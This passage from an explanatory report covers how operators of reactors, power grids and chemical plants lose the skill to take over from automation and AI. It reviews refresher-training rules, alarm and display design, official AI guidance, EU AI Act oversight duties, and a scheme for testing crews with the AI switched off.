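| North American grid operators (NERC) | No minimum comparable to the other two | Training in tasks that affect reliability, a check that operators can do them, and yearly restoration training |

Reactor operators must work a minimum of 56 to 60 hours a quarter, and one who misses this minimum has to complete 40 hours of shift work under supervision before resuming. The minimum is only about 11% of full-time work, and an operator could spend all of it watching a plant that runs normally. The requirement keeps operators familiar with the control room and the state of the plant. The yearly test comes closer to measuring takeover readiness because operators have to respond to faults, but they know it is a test and have prepared for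 it.

The rule for pilots sets a minimum number of landings, which exercise a real but narrow manual skill. The long-haul pilots in Haslbeck's study made about three landings a month, roughly three times the US minimum, and still flew less accurately than their short-haul colleagues. Landings also give little practice in navigation and fault-finding, which the pilots in Casner's study did badly.

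NERC's training standard, PER-005, usefully requires companies to identify the tasks that affect reliability and verify that each operator can perform them. But passing one check is weak evidence that an operator can still perform a task three years later, and the standard requires simulation in emergency training only for companies with certain critical limits or protection arrangements. Another NERC standard requires control centers to test their backup arrangements every year by running on them for at least two hours. This could be valuable practice, but the backup usually has its own copy of the main software, so the crew may never work without that software.

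Vogel and colleagues say that the chemical industry has no refresher standard comparable to those in aviation and shipping. Of the other industries' requirements, the reactor operators' yearly test is the best starting point for measuring crisis skill. A regulator could improve it by requiring operators to take part of the test without notice and without the usual aids.

### Designing automation for a takeover

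Better design can give operators more time and clearer information, which even perfectly skilled operators need. In the invented chemical reactor, a clogged filter makes the controller open the cooling valve steadily further. The screen could show that the valve will be fully open at 5 p.m. and that the controller will then reduce the flow of chemicals. An operator who saw this at 3 p.m. would know both the present danger and what the controller will do next, so a later mode change would not surprise her.

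The controller should also hand over while it can still compensate for the fault. In the earlier example, an alarm at 80% valve opening gave the operator 90 minutes before the reaction became impossible to stop. If the filter clogged twice as fast, the same alarm would come 30 minutes before the valve was fully open and give the operator only 60 minutes. A fixed threshold therefore gives the shortest warning when the fault is fastest. A better alarm would calculate the time left before the danger point and sound when it falls to, say, twice what the crew needs. For a crew that needs 35 minutes, it would sound 70 minutes before the danger point, with the valve about 87% open in the slow case and 73% in the fast one. But a brief disturbance can make the valve move quickly and cause false alarms, so engineers would have to average its speed over several minutes.

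Failures should be just as visible. An aid that stops should blank its part of the screen or mark the data as old, rather than leave the last values in place, as FirstEnergy's chart recorders did. This costs little, but it works only for failures the equipment can detect, so an aid that gives a wrong diagnosis with no sign of uncertainty will still appear to be working.

Adaptive automation moves work between the machine and the operator during the shift. It might take over routine tasks when the operator is busy and return them when the shift is quiet. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people monitored an automated engine-control task in a simple flight simulation. When the system returned the task to them for ten minutes in the middle of the session, they were better at detecting the automation's failures later in the session. Nobody has shown that such short periods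 of manual control also prevent skill decay over years.

Adaptive automation also creates more transfers of control, and each one can cause confusion about who is doing what. Software that measures workload by counting an operator's inputs may classify her as idle while she is studying a developing fault, and interrupt her with routine work. Scheduling transfers at fixed times, announcing them and letting the operator refuse would avoid most of these problems.

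Some tools help people perform a procedure they no longer remember well. Kluge's group tested gaze guiding, in which software directs the operator's eyes to the next control and explains the step. Kluge thinks this might partly compensate for lost readiness. It can only do so when the sequence of steps is known, and a failure that disables the control software might disable the guidance too.

Finally, a company can have crews accept more false alarms while an aid is missing. In Gan and Gan's example, staff who lose a strong checker would detect 21.5% of errors if they wrongly flagged 5% of correct items, and 50.6% if they wrongly flagged 20%. An operator without the diagnostic program could similarly investigate doubtful readings that she would normally let pass. This would lead to more unnecessary investigations and shutdowns, which would be tolerable at many plants for a few hours.

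### What AI guidance and law require

Official advice on AI now mentions skill decay. In December 2025, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and partners from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance on AI in industrial control systems. It warns that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when the AI or another system fails, and that operators may miss safety information if the AI misses it.

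The agencies' most useful recommendation is to train teams to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or voltage readings, or their own senses. They also recommend clear operating procedures and AI that documents how it reached its output. They advise that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments.

Checking readings gives operators practice in part of diagnosis and guards against automation bias. But the guidance's section on educating staff does not specify how often operators should work without AI or how well they should perform when they do. A company could follow that section by holding a yearly course, without ever switching the AI off.

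Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, with attention to automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that neither article specifies how those people should stay competent when the AI does the routine work.

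These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, in force since July 2026, moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act, including safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water, and the later date applies to AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. A tool that only forecasts demand may not count as a safety component, so some control room AI could fall outside these articles even though operators come to depend on it. A company that must comply could define "necessary competence" as a measured level of unaided performance, which an inspector could check.

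### Testing a crew without its automation

Measuring takeover readiness requires a simulator, an instructor and a timestamped log of events. A control center with six crews, for example, might give each crew four test exercises a year, hidden among ordinary training sessions. The exercises should cover different kinds of failure, because each kind tests different abilities.

| Exercise | What the crew sees | What it measures |
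|---|---|---|
| The AI stops | A clear message that it is unavailable | Skill, and how much work the crew can do by hand |
| The AI or alarm system stalls | Normal-looking screens that no longer change | Time to notice |
| The AI gives a wrong diagnosis | A plausible recommendation that an independent reading contradicts | Automation bias |
| Nothing fails | An ordinary session | Unnecessary interventions |

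The test has to come before that day's training, because a warm-up would hide any decay. The instructor can then let the crew repeat the exercise. Fast improvement suggests that the skill had faded, while slow improvement suggests that the crew never learned it.

For each exercise, the instructor records when the crew noticed the failure, when it reached the right diagnosis and when it brought the process to a safe state. These times mean little unless the company compares them with the time the process allows. Where the work is continuous, the log should also show how many tasks the crew completes in an hour, since even a skilled crew may be unable to keep up with the work.

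Times also reveal a decline sooner than pass marks do. With 24 exercises a year, a fall in the true pass rate from 90% to 70% would be less than two standard errors, so it could easily look like chance. If crews take ten minutes on average to reach a diagnosis, with a standard deviation of four minutes, a slowdown of 2.3 minutes would already stand out by two standard errors. (Both figures treat the exercises as independent, which is optimistic when the same crews take several.)

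When the test is repeated, the scenarios must be unfamiliar to the crews but comparable from year to year. The company can achieve both with a pool of 24 scenarios. Each year, every scenario goes to one crew, in a rotation that gives no crew the same scenario twice in six years. The yearly average then always covers the same 24 scenarios. Crews talk to each other, so instructors should change surface details such as the location of the fault.

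The average response time can be acceptable even if one crew is slow, and that crew may be on shift during a crisis. The company should therefore apply its limit to the slowest results and decide in advance what to do if they exceed it. It could add practice, make the automation hand over earlier or return some routine faults to people, then test again. If crews expect punishment for a poor result, they will try to find out when the tests are coming, and the tests will no longer be a surprise.

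Simulator tests cannot show how carefully someone watches on a quiet night shift. Airport security software checks screeners' attention during real work by occasionally inserting a fake image of a weapon into a real X-ray scan and recording whether the screener reports it. A control room could similarly insert a harmless false reading, provided the display identifies it as a test within seconds and the software never inserts one during a real disturbance. An operator might still dismiss a real fault as another test, so the company should try the method in a simulator first.

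The company should run the first round of tests before it switches on a new AI system, because it cannot measure the crews' earlier performance afterwards. A company with two control centers could introduce the AI at one a year or two before the other and run the same tests at both. If unaided performance falls only where crews use the AI, the company will have much better evidence of the AI's effect on their skills than any industry has today.
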